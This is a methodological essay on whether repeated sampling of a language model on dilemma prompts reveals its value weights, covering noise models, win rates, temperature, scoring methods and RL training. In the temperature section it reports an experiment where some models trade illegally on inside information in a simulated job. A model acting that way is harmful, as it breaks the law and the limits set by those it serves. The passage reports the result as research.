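# Do sampling frequencies on dilemma prompts measure a language model's value weights?

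## What a 60/40 split could mean

People ask large language models for advice, and some requests set one value against another, such as safety against privacy. To find out which values count for more in a model's answers, researchers often give it a two-sided dilemma many times, count the answers, and treat the counts as the weight the model gives to each value. This inference can fail because quite different processes inside a model can produce the same counts.

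Suppose a nurse tells a language model in confidence that a colleague treats patients while impaired, and the model must answer "report" or "keep the confidence". The case sets patient safety against confidentiality, and a researcher can raise or lower the stakes by changing the number of patients at risk. In 100 samples, the model answers "report" 60 times. This result does not by itself establish that the model gives safety more weight than confidentiality, or that the ratio of the weights is 60 to 40.

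### Where the variation comes from

Models work with tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, single characters or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Sampling picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variability to the sampling step. The distribution for the nurse's prompt is the same on every run, and only the random draw differs.

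Before sampling, the program divides the model's scores by a setting called temperature. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and high temperatures make the probabilities more equal. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the program always takes the most likely token. If "report" and "keep" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at the normal setting, then at temperature zero the nurse gets "report" 100 times out of 100, even though the model and the dilemma are the same.

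The choice probability is the chance that a model gives a particular answer to a given prompt under a given decoding setting. The sampling frequency, here 60 in 100, estimates this probability. When the model answers in free text, many different sentences can mean "report". *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) summarises how Scherrer and colleagues handle this. They define the likelihood of an action as the total probability of all responses that express it. They can't add up every possible response, so they estimate the total by sampling repeatedly and averaging over several phrasings and both orders of the options.

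The meaning of a 60/40 split also depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its split may be a forecast of what some author would write after the nurse's message. A post-trained model is trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards, and people usually mean this kind when they talk about an assistant's values.

### Two meanings of "value weight"

In the modest sense, a value weight is a parameter that summarises choices. Let $n$ be the number of patients at risk, $w_S$ the weight on each patient's safety and $w_C$ the weight on one kept confidence. The gap in favour of reporting is then

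$$\Delta = w_S\,n - w_C .$$

The ratio $w_C/w_S$ is the number of endangered patients that offsets one broken confidence. If the ratio is 3, a model that follows the formula perfectly reports when four patients are at risk, keeps the confidence when two are, and is indifferent when exactly three are. The formula only describes the model's choices, not what happens inside the model. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit similar weights to models' choices in economic games and note that their rule can describe the choices even if the model never computes the values in it.

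In the more demanding sense, a value weight is a quantity that the model represents internally and that causes its choices, so changing the quantity changes the answer. "The model weighs safety over confidentiality" seems to be a claim of this kind. Evidence that a model has value weights in the modest sense does not show that it has them in this one. Wasson and colleagues make this point about rankings. They argue that a model can't properly be described as weighing the options if no ordering of them fits its choices, but that choices that do fit an ordering may still come from a process with no moral content.

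Even the modest sense has limits, because a parameter that summarises one kind of response may not summarise another. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for profiling models' values, compared how strongly models endorse a value on its own with what they choose when two values conflict. The endorsement predicted the choice in only ten of 35 configurations.

### Four processes, one frequency

The process that comes closest to the tempting conclusion is a small, graded gap in value with noise on top. In the usual version the noise is logistic, and the choice probability is

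$$P(\text{report}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} .$$

$\beta$ is the precision of the choice. At $\beta = 0$ the model chooses each option half the time, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the higher-valued option almost every time. A choice probability of 0.6 requires $\beta\Delta = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, which is the log-odds of "report". If this is how the model works, it puts patient safety narrowly above confidentiality at these stakes, and the share of "report" would rise smoothly with each additional patient.

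Even then, 60 to 40 is not the ratio of the weights. Suppose the prompt mentions five patients. If each patient adds 1 to the log-odds, one confidence offsets about 4.6 patients. If each patient adds only 0.1, one confidence offsets slightly less than one patient. Both models answer "report" 60% of the time, so the frequency determines only the product of precision and gap. Abels and colleagues handle the same confound with a convention that the sizes of their main weights sum to one, which leaves precision to account for the remaining scale.

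Suppose that in 80% of samples the dilemma has no bearing on the answer and the model in effect flips a coin, while in the other 20% it always answers "report". It then answers "report" in $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$ of samples. Abels and colleagues include such lapses in their model, as a fixed chance that the choice ignores all values and falls evenly on the available options. On this account, safety decisively outweighs confidentiality whenever values affect the answer, and the 60% mostly reflects how rarely they do. A researcher who inferred a slim margin would be right about its direction but badly wrong about its size. If the rate of coin flips stays at 80%, they alone produce 40 "keep" answers in every 100, so "report" could not rise above 60% even with a thousand patients at risk.

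A split can also occur when a model alternates between two firm rankings. In 60% of samples it ranks safety well above confidentiality, and in the other 40% it does the reverse. Wasson and colleagues consider this possibility particularly relevant to language models, whose decisions, they argue, should represent a range of permissible moral orderings. If the model does alternate this way, it has no single weight to measure, and none of the samples reflects the mild preference for safety that the average suggests.

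With only two options, the alternating rankings and the graded gap are hard to tell apart even in theory. In a random utility model, each option's value varies from draw to draw and the higher-valued option is chosen, so every draw produces a ranking there too. The two explanations differ in how far apart the values are within a draw. Adding a few patients will flip many choices if the values are close in most draws, but hardly any if they are always far apart. A single prompt doesn't show how close the values are, which is why tests for a mixture of orderings fit ranking models to choices among many options.

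The last process depends mostly on the order of the options and has very little to do with patients. Suppose the researcher shuffles the options so that "report" comes first in half the prompts. The model always answers "report" when it comes first, and answers it 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is $(1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$, but the model picks whichever option comes first in 90% of samples. The content of the options makes a difference only because the model sometimes picks "report" from second place and never picks "keep the confidence" from there. That asymmetry might reflect a slight pull towards safety, or a habit attached to the word "report". Without the shuffling, the researcher would have found 100% or 20% depending on which option came first, and would have drawn opposite conclusions about the model's values. This is a realistic worry, because *STONIC* also found that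 option order changes choices.

Collecting more samples does not help distinguish these four processes. Ten thousand runs would give the choice probability to within about one percentage point, and all four would still fit it. Real models may also combine them, for instance a graded gap with a moderate position effect and a few lapses. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the prompt, or at least record which option came first, and check how the 60/40 split varies.

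### 60% of samples and 60% of dilemmas

Published figures on models' values often look like the nurse's 60% but rest on a different count. The model answers many different dilemmas, typically once each, and the researcher works out how often one value beats another. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) gives a typical definition of this win rate:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of times the model prefers value } i}{\text{number of dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ both occur}} .$$

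Suppose a test has 100 workplace dilemmas that set safety against confidentiality, 60 with grave danger to patients and 40 with trivial danger. A model with a fixed weight and no randomness reports the danger in the 60 grave cases and keeps quiet in the rest. Its win rate for safety is 0.6, but its sampling frequency on any one dilemma is either 100% or zero. A second model that chooses safety 60% of the time on every dilemma has the same expected win rate. If half of the grave cases are replaced with trivial ones, the first model's win rate drops to 0.3, although its weight has not changed. A win rate therefore depends on the mix of dilemmas as well as on the model. *Growth First, Care Second?* calculates its rates both for all its dilemmas together and separately for each subreddit (a discussion community on the website Reddit), which at least shows part of that dependence.

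*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) is an early example. The study had GPT-4 write everyday dilemmas and attach values to each of the two possible actions, then kept 1,360 of them. One asks whether an employee should risk a stable job to expose a company that hides a drug's harmful side effects. When a model chose an action, the study counted that action's values as selected and the other action's values as neglected. The model's preference for a value was the difference between the two counts, normalised for how often each kind of value appears in the set. GPT-4-turbo scored 9.4% in favour of truthfulness, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 9.7% against it.

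These percentages contain almost no information about how often a model would change its answer to the same dilemma, because Chiu and colleagues used greedy decoding. To check how much the answers varied, they also put 100 of the dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo five times. On average it chose to act in 45.6 of them, with a standard deviation of 1.02. If each answer had been an independent random choice with a 45.6% chance of acting, the standard deviation would have been about 5. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the model was almost evenly split on only a handful of the 100 dilemmas under that setting.

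The counts behind such a preference can be very small. Chiu and colleagues also compared GPT-4-turbo's choices with the principles published by its developer, OpenAI, including one about protecting people's privacy. Privacy and confidentiality together scored 6.0, while the opposing values, mainly transparency, scored 7.5. The researchers took the difference of 1.5 to indicate that the model favours disclosure, contrary to the principle. If the model had decided one or two dilemmas the other way, privacy and confidentiality could have scored higher than the opposing values.

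*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, with 3,302 dilemmas that each escalate over five steps. Three language models labelled every action with a value from moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. Nine models then chose between the actions. On average, they chose care over loyalty in 81% of comparisons and care over fairness in 52%. Wu and colleagues treat these rates as value priorities, and take the near-even split between care and fairness to suggest a fundamental tension between compassion and justice. But a model with a clear preference in every dilemma would produce the same 52% if it chose care in 52 of every 100 dilemmas and fairness in the other 48. The win rate therefore can't show whether there is any tension within single dilemmas, which is where it would have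 to appear.

The 81% is not reliable evidence of a value weight either, because the care options may have had more at stake. Wasson and colleagues grouped their vignettes into blocks of similar severity, but human raters still judged violations of physical care to be more severe than violations of loyalty in every block. A model that responded only to severity would therefore seem to put care above loyalty. Wu and colleagues themselves argue from their win rates that models lack stable moral principles, and they concede that nobody knows whether a language model has values of its own.

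### Why choices alone do not fix preferences

Economists face the same problem with people, who also choose differently when given the same options again. According to Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, researchers cannot infer preferences from such choices without assumptions about how the noise in the values is distributed. Suppose safety comes out ahead by 1 unit in 60% of samples, and confidentiality by 3 units in the other 40%. The model answers "report" most of the time, but the average gap is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, in favour of confidentiality. This cannot happen with logistic noise, which is symmetric, so the more frequent answer always has the higher average value. But the symmetry is an assumption the researcher makes. In an earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that researchers cannot use choices alone to test assumptions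 about the noise separately from assumptions about the preferences.

One solution is to record response times as well, which under certain conditions reveal preferences without an assumption about the noise. This method does not carry over directly to a model that answers with a single token, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy case as for a hard one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that behaviour alone does not determine what an agent values. They divide an agent into a reward function, which states what it values, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and bias. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that behaviour anyway.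 At least three explanations therefore fit a model that answers "report". It may value reporting and act on that value, it may value keeping the confidence and reliably do the opposite of what it values, or it may value nothing and just produce that answer. Watching the model in more situations does not remove the ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, when simplicity means the length of the shortest program that generates the reward and planner. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a sensible account of an agent and its exact negative are about equally simple. Degenerate accounts, such as the one in which the agent values nothing, are among the simplest. An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative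 assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and these cannot come from the observations alone.

Their argument concerns human behaviour and mostly deterministic choices, though they note that the formalism can also represent pseudo-random ones. Few researchers will worry about a model that systematically pursues the opposite of its values. The coin flips and alternating rankings are more plausible, and in those cases the meaning of the 60 depends on which assumption is chosen. Abels and colleagues state their assumptions and estimate the weights together with the noise. For each game they wrote 500 scenarios. They ran 100 of these ten times each, to learn how variable the choices are and how often the model lapses, and the other 400 once each, to cover a wider range of tradeoffs. The nurse experiment consists of 100 runs of a single prompt,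 so it does not vary the tradeoff.

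## Measuring the choice probability: samples, token probabilities and temperature

Before varying the number of patients, a researcher needs a reliable estimate of the choice probability for the nurse's original prompt. The researcher can collect many answers and count them, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. The decoding settings affect both methods, and with different settings the same model and prompt can give anything from an almost even split to unanimous answers.

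### Counting answers

To count answers, the researcher first fixes everything that could change the distribution, including the exact model version, any standing instructions before the nurse's message, the wording, the order of the options, the temperature and the maximum response length. Each sample comes from a new conversation, so no answer can influence the next. Using a rule written in advance, the researcher sorts the responses into "report", "keep the confidence", refusals and responses that fit none of these, then publishes all four counts and the settings.

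The four counts matter because the percentage depends on which responses are in the denominator. Suppose 100 responses include 48 that choose "report", 32 that choose "keep the confidence" and 20 refusals. "Report" makes up 60% of the responses that pick an option, but 48% of all responses. If the model had been forced to choose in the 20 refusals, the share of "report" could have been anywhere from 48% to 68%.

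A refusal can also amount to a choice. If the assistant declines to answer, it reports nobody and keeps the confidence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) treats refusals this way. Its experiments give models simulated jobs, such as monitoring an industrial site, and record only whether the model takes one easily detected action, such as entering a code to stop a chemical leak. Declining to act and waiting for a human both count as not taking the action. This rule leaves no missing answers, but it doesn't distinguish a refusal from a considered decision to hold back.

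Technical failures are a separate problem because they aren't evidence of how the model resolves the dilemma. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, planned 45,600 responses to economics problems and lost 198 to errors and cut-off text. He left these unscored instead of counting them as wrong, and checked that they were spread evenly across his four experimental conditions. The nurse experiment needs a similar check. If longer responses are more likely both to be cut off and to choose "report", dropping the cut-off ones makes the share of "report" too low.

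High temperatures produce more responses that a scoring rule cannot parse. *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a study of creative writing, found that a temperature of 1.5 moved about 13 percentage points of probability from tokens that had been plausible under the model to other tokens. A stray token can also make a one-word answer impossible to score. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), raising the temperature of a Mistral model from 0.2 to 2.0 made the formatting of its answers vary more but left the ratings largely the same. A rule that accepted only perfectly formatted answers might have made this look like a change in the ratings.

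### Reading token probabilities

If the model answers in one word, the researcher can read the choice probability from the next-token distribution where the answer begins. This takes a single call and has no sampling error, but it requires the model's weights or a service that returns token probabilities. Counting sampled answers requires only the text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that commercial services rarely expose these probabilities.

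Several tokens can begin the same answer, for example "report" with and without a capital letter, so the researcher adds their probabilities. Suppose the "report" tokens add up to 0.54 and the "keep" tokens to 0.36. Dividing each by their total of 0.90 gives 60/40. The other 0.10 belongs to tokens such as "I", which could begin a refusal or either answer. Leaving it out has little effect on the estimate when it is this small.

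The first-token method can be far off when most responses begin with a word other than the two options. Suppose "report" has a probability of 0.06, "keep" has 0.04 and "I" has 0.90. The method compares only the first two, so it gives 60/40 in favour of reporting. But if responses that begin with "I" recommend reporting 20% of the time, the share of full answers that recommend it is $0.06 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. The nurse receives the full answer, so the choice probability is 24%, not 60%.

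A researcher can guard against this by checking that the leftover probability is small and by comparing the first-token figure with a batch of full answers. The prompt can also help by asking for only the option's label, since the first token is then the whole answer if the model complies. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to respond with only "A" or "B".

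Researchers disagree about which scoring method is best. Didenko and colleagues describe a study in which Shen and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to ten models. Answers were volatile and biased towards particular options under every scoring method. Scoring the probability of the whole answer text was the most robust method, although earlier work had favoured letting the model write freely.

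### How many samples are enough

A sampling frequency is only an estimate, so it needs an interval around it. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions because it still works for small samples and for frequencies near 0% or 100%. If $\hat p$ is the observed frequency, $n$ is the number of samples and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

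For an observed frequency of 60%, this gives about 31–83% with 10 samples, 50–69% with 100 and 55–65% with 400. The lower end at 100 samples is 50.2%, so the nurse's result only just rules out a choice probability of 50%. With 10 samples, 50% would have been well inside the range. Unanimous answers also leave some doubt. Ten "report" answers out of ten are compatible with a choice probability as low as 72%, and a hundred out of a hundred with one as low as 96%.

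Mazeika and colleagues ran most of their prompts ten times. That is too few to measure any single choice well, but they fitted one set of values to very many comparisons, so errors in individual frequencies could partly cancel. Even so, their fitted values for GPT-4o were more sensitive to the number of samples than to the temperature.

The interval covers only random variation among answers to one exact prompt. A researcher who collects 20 answers to each of five versions of the prompt can't treat them as 100 independent draws, because answers to the same version tend to resemble each other. More runs also do little to make a result general. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

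### What temperature does to a 60/40 split

Let $z_i$ now be the score that the model gives to token $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, after dividing them by the temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The log-odds of "report" against "keep" are therefore

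$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{report}}(T)}{p_{\text{keep}}(T)} = \frac{z_{\text{report}}-z_{\text{keep}}}{T} .$$

At $T = 1$, the nurse's 60/40 split has log-odds of 0.405. The log-odds double to 0.811 at $T = 0.5$, giving a 69/31 split, and halve to 0.203 at $T = 2$, giving 55/45. As $T$ approaches zero, they grow without limit and the split approaches 100/0.

In the graded-gap account, the log-odds equal $\beta\Delta$, so dividing them by $T$ has the same effect as dividing the precision $\beta$ by $T$. The gap $\Delta$ and the number of patients at which the model is indifferent stay the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the answers more consistent without adding any weight to patient safety.

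Some sampling settings remove tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With a top-p of 0.5, "report" alone reaches the threshold, so the split becomes 100/0. With a top-p of 0.9, both answers are kept and the split stays at 60/40. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, so a top-k of 1 also gives 100/0.

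Four researchers could therefore report frequencies of 100%, 69%, 60% and 55% for the same model and prompt, and all be correct. A frequency can't be interpreted without its decoding setting. If the answer is a single token and the sampler hasn't excluded any tokens, researchers can convert a frequency to its value at $T = 1$ by multiplying its log-odds by the temperature used, so a 69/31 split at $T = 0.5$ becomes 60/40. A result from temperature zero can't be converted, because 51/49 and 99/1 both become 100/0 at that setting.

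Temperature affects win rates too. If a model favours safety 60/40 in each of ten dilemmas, its expected win rate for safety is 60% at $T = 1$ and 100% at temperature zero. *DailyDilemmas* used temperature zero. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias an average in this way. In one of Miller's examples, with single-token true/false answers, the expected score rose from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature fell from one to zero.

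Consistency scores also depend on temperature. Libert and colleagues calculate a model's decisiveness as $1 - 4p(1-p)$, averaged over several levels of stakes, where $p$ is the rate at which the model takes the action. On the nurse's prompt alone, a one-word answer would score 0.04 at $T = 1$, 0.15 at $T = 0.5$ and 1 at $T = 0$. They ran their main experiments at $T = 0.7$ to imitate realistic use, and they evaluate the model together with its sampling settings and tools. That makes sense for predicting what a deployed assistant will do, but it is a weaker basis for claims about the model's values, because changing the temperature can change the score.

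### Answers longer than one token

The formula applies to each token separately, so it doesn't carry over to a whole answer. Suppose the first token commits the model to one of two openings. At $T = 1$, the model opens with the nurse's trust in 60% of samples and with the danger to patients in 40%. After the first opening it recommends reporting one time in three, and after the second it always does. The total probability that it recommends reporting is $0.6 \times 1/3 + 0.4 = 0.6$, the same 60% as before. At other temperatures, the results are quite different.

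| Temperature | "Report" as a one-word answer | "Report" after one of the two openings |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 68% |

At temperature zero, the model always starts with trust, because that opening is more likely, and then always keeps the confidence. It never gives the answer found in most samples at $T = 1$. When the model writes a reasoning trace, temperature affects many more token choices before the answer.

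In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success rate depends on temperature in tasks with correct answers, such as programming and mathematics problems. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate either started at 100% at temperature zero and fell, or started at 0%, rose to a peak and then fell. Dilemmas have no correct answer, but the sampling works the same way, so the frequency of "report" could also rise and then fall as temperature increases.

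### Why the temperature experiments seem to conflict

Some experiments find that temperature hardly matters, and others find that it changes a model's behaviour dramatically. The results differ mostly because the experiments measured different things.

The largest effect of temperature was on the frequency of a single choice. Libert and colleagues repeated a published scenario in which a share-trading model can act illegally on inside information. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 samples at each and no top-p cut. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Mistral Small's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed near zero at every temperature.

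The one-token formula cannot explain the DeepSeek result. Under the formula, raising the temperature can move a minority answer towards an even split but never past it, and a choice that is exactly even at one temperature is even at every temperature above zero. The 53.3% is within sampling error of an even split, but if the true rate were even, the formula would predict about 50% at all other positive temperatures, with no peak. A rate that starts low and peaks in the middle looks more like the second curve that Orly and colleagues describe.

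The flat results are easier to explain, because temperature can spread answers out only if the model gives some probability to more than one of them. If a model gives one answer with a probability of 99.9% at $T = 1$, doubling the temperature only lowers it to about 97%. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, saw an extreme case. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate people's abilities from 1 to 5, based on sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added. The model gave every "only" sentence the top rating in all 20 runs at $T = 1$. On a subset of the sentences, its ratings stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2.

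The studies that report stability mostly compare rankings or fitted values, which can stay the same while frequencies change. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a value to each outcome from many pairwise choices and compared the values across temperatures. The correlation was above 0.99 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but a correlation ignores the overall scale. If halving the temperature doubled every gap between the fitted values, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though every 60/40 choice had become 69/31. Their result is evidence that the relative sizes of the values stay similar across temperatures, but not that any particular frequency does.

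*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on rankings of 15 countries by traits such as culture and life expectancy. Llama 3.3 70B was run at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing between two countries. Only 8 of 150 significance tests showed a difference between temperatures, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

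These tests were unlikely to detect a change in a choice like the nurse's. They left out pairs of answers in which the model changed its choice when the two countries swapped places, and near-even choices are the most likely to change in this way. Each test also pooled the results for all 105 pairs of countries, so a shift from 60/40 to 69/31 in one pair would hardly affect the result.

*GYROval* ranks models, not options. It scores each model by the share of its answers that fall on one side of a cultural divide. Didenko and colleagues tested 11 of their 20 models at a second temperature. The order of the models held up across temperatures, languages, topics and roles, even where the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Temperature alone may account for little of that movement. But if temperature moves every model's score in a similar way, the order will stay the same however much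 the individual scores change.

Averaging repeated samples also hides how much they vary. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a model grade 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five grades rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at $T = 1$, but the average grades matched the known order of the responses equally well at each temperature, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. The order was easy to recover because the responses came from three widely separated levels.

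Rankings are not always this stable when the temperature changes. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), four models rated writers by their spelling, at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.955 for GPT-4o but only 0.832 for a small Llama model, so many items could have changed rank.

### When the settings are out of reach

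A researcher who uses a commercial service may have no control over temperature. Some models, especially those that reason before they answer, accept only the default setting, and some services ignore an unsupported setting without returning an error. The rules change between versions, so the researcher has to check the documentation for the exact model. The researcher can also test the setting by repeatedly requesting something with many acceptable answers, such as a random first name, at a low and a high temperature. If the answers vary equally at both, the setting probably has no effect.

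The three models whose curves stayed flat near zero in the insider-trading experiment may have had such a strong tendency to refuse that temperature made no difference, but the curves would look the same if the service had ignored the temperature setting. If a service ignores the setting and also hides token probabilities, the researcher can only count answers at the default temperature, and needs about 400 calls per prompt to estimate the choice probability to within five percentage points.

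Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly change the results of the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then differs too. Didenko and colleagues quote a warning about this from the documentation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They also cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 responses were identical, but Didenko and colleagues say such settings slow the server by about a third.

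Akimitsu found, on a larger scale, that answers still varied at temperature zero. He gave 38 models each version of his economics problems five times, and scored consistency as one minus a fifth of the number of times the answer changed. The averages for his four conditions were between 0.86 and 0.88, or about 0.6 to 0.7 changes over five runs. Reasoning models tended to switch between answers, while models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong one. Reasoning models produce longer texts, which give small differences more chances to grow, but the temperature setting may also have had no effect on some of them.

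For the nurse's one-word answer, batching should rarely matter, because log-odds of 0.405 are far from a tie. Longer answers are less predictable. In the insider-trading experiment at temperature zero, DeepSeek's rate was 5.3% (16 of 300 runs) and Mistral Small's was between 59% and 76%. If every run used the same prompt, deterministic decoding would have given 0% or 100% in both cases. The softmax formula cannot convert these rates into log-odds, because they come from the server or from a temperature setting that did not fully apply.

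## Choosing what to sample: base models and post-trained models

Many open models come in two versions, a base model and a post-trained model made from it. A researcher could put the nurse's dilemma to either one and get 60 "report" answers in 100, but that count would mean something different for each model.

### What each split describes

If a base model's prompt is the nurse's message followed by "Answer:", its probabilities estimate how such a text would continue. Some of these texts are ethics exercises that almost always end in a report, and others are stories or forum threads in which people keep quiet. Suppose the model assigns 60% probability to the first kind and 40% to the second. It then answers "report" in about 60% of samples, even though none of the writers it imitates is close to undecided. Putting "From a nursing ethics textbook" above the message would probably raise the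 share of "report", but we wouldn't conclude from this that the model had started to care more about patients.

It is also unclear whether such a forecast is about what people ought to do or what they actually do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models both questions about dilemmas over whether to report someone. The answers differ, and the size of the difference depends partly on whether the model is an instruction-tuned or a reasoning-tuned version of OLMo, a family of open models. The human annotators were unanimous on the reporting decision in only 61% of cases, so there is real disagreement for a base model to mirror.

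Post-training changes the next-token probabilities so that responses that people or automatic checks rated highly become more likely. Researchers call the result a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and it no longer forecasts anything in particular. A 60/40 split means that six nurses in ten get advice to report. To learn about an assistant's values, researchers have to sample the post-trained model in the chat format its developers trained it on. The base model is still worth sampling for comparison, because the assistant may have inherited its split from it.

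### How reward training moves the log-odds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if reward is the only goal, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. If "report" scored 0.001 more than "keep the confidence", the best policy would choose "report" 100% of the time.

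Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the version they started from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability of "report", $p$ the trained model's probability, and $r_R$ and $r_K$ the rewards for reporting and for keeping the confidence. Training then aims to maximise

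$$J(p) = p\,r_R + (1-p)\,r_K - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

The bracket is the KL divergence, which is zero when $p = q$. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the precision from the graded-gap formula. $J$ has its maximum where its derivative is zero:

$$r_R - r_K - \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right] = 0 .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{r_R - r_K}{\beta} .$$

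The new log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for any two responses. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and an evenly split reference model, a reward gap of 0.04 in favour of reporting adds 0.4 to the log-odds and produces a 60/40 split. A gap of 0.1 gives 73/27, and a gap of 0.5 gives more than 99/1. Weaker penalties make the split more sensitive to the reward gap. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used $\beta$, and at that setting a gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A 60/40 split from an even start would then need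 a gap of 0.0004, which is probably smaller than the error of any reward model.

If the two rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. A 60/40 split in an assistant may therefore be left over from pretraining, unchanged by the reward. It may even be what remains of a stronger lean that training reduced. Suppose the reference model is split 80/20 in favour of safety, which gives log-odds of 1.386. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of about 0.098 in favour of confidentiality subtracts about 0.98 and leaves 0.405, which is 60/40 again. A reader who took the 60% as a preference for safety that the developers had trained into the model would be wrong, because training moved the model towards confidentiality.

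The trained split doesn't estimate the annotators' split either. Reward models are usually fitted on the assumption that the log-odds of annotators preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards. If 60% of annotators prefer "report", the reward gap is 0.405. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that produces each response half the time, the optimal policy then produces "report" 98% of the time. Divided votes are common. For example, Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known training projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

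### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case in which the optimum is known. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The formula implies that the odds between the two numbers should not change. Under ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 made the less likely answer the more likely one, which cannot happen at the optimum when the rewards are equal.

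Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents this kind of collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some in the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward maximisation itself causes the collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. The proof is sound, but the remaining probability can be tiny. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, $\beta = 0.01$ and the reward gap is 0.5, the lower-reward answer keeps a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is too small for it to appear in any practical number of samples.

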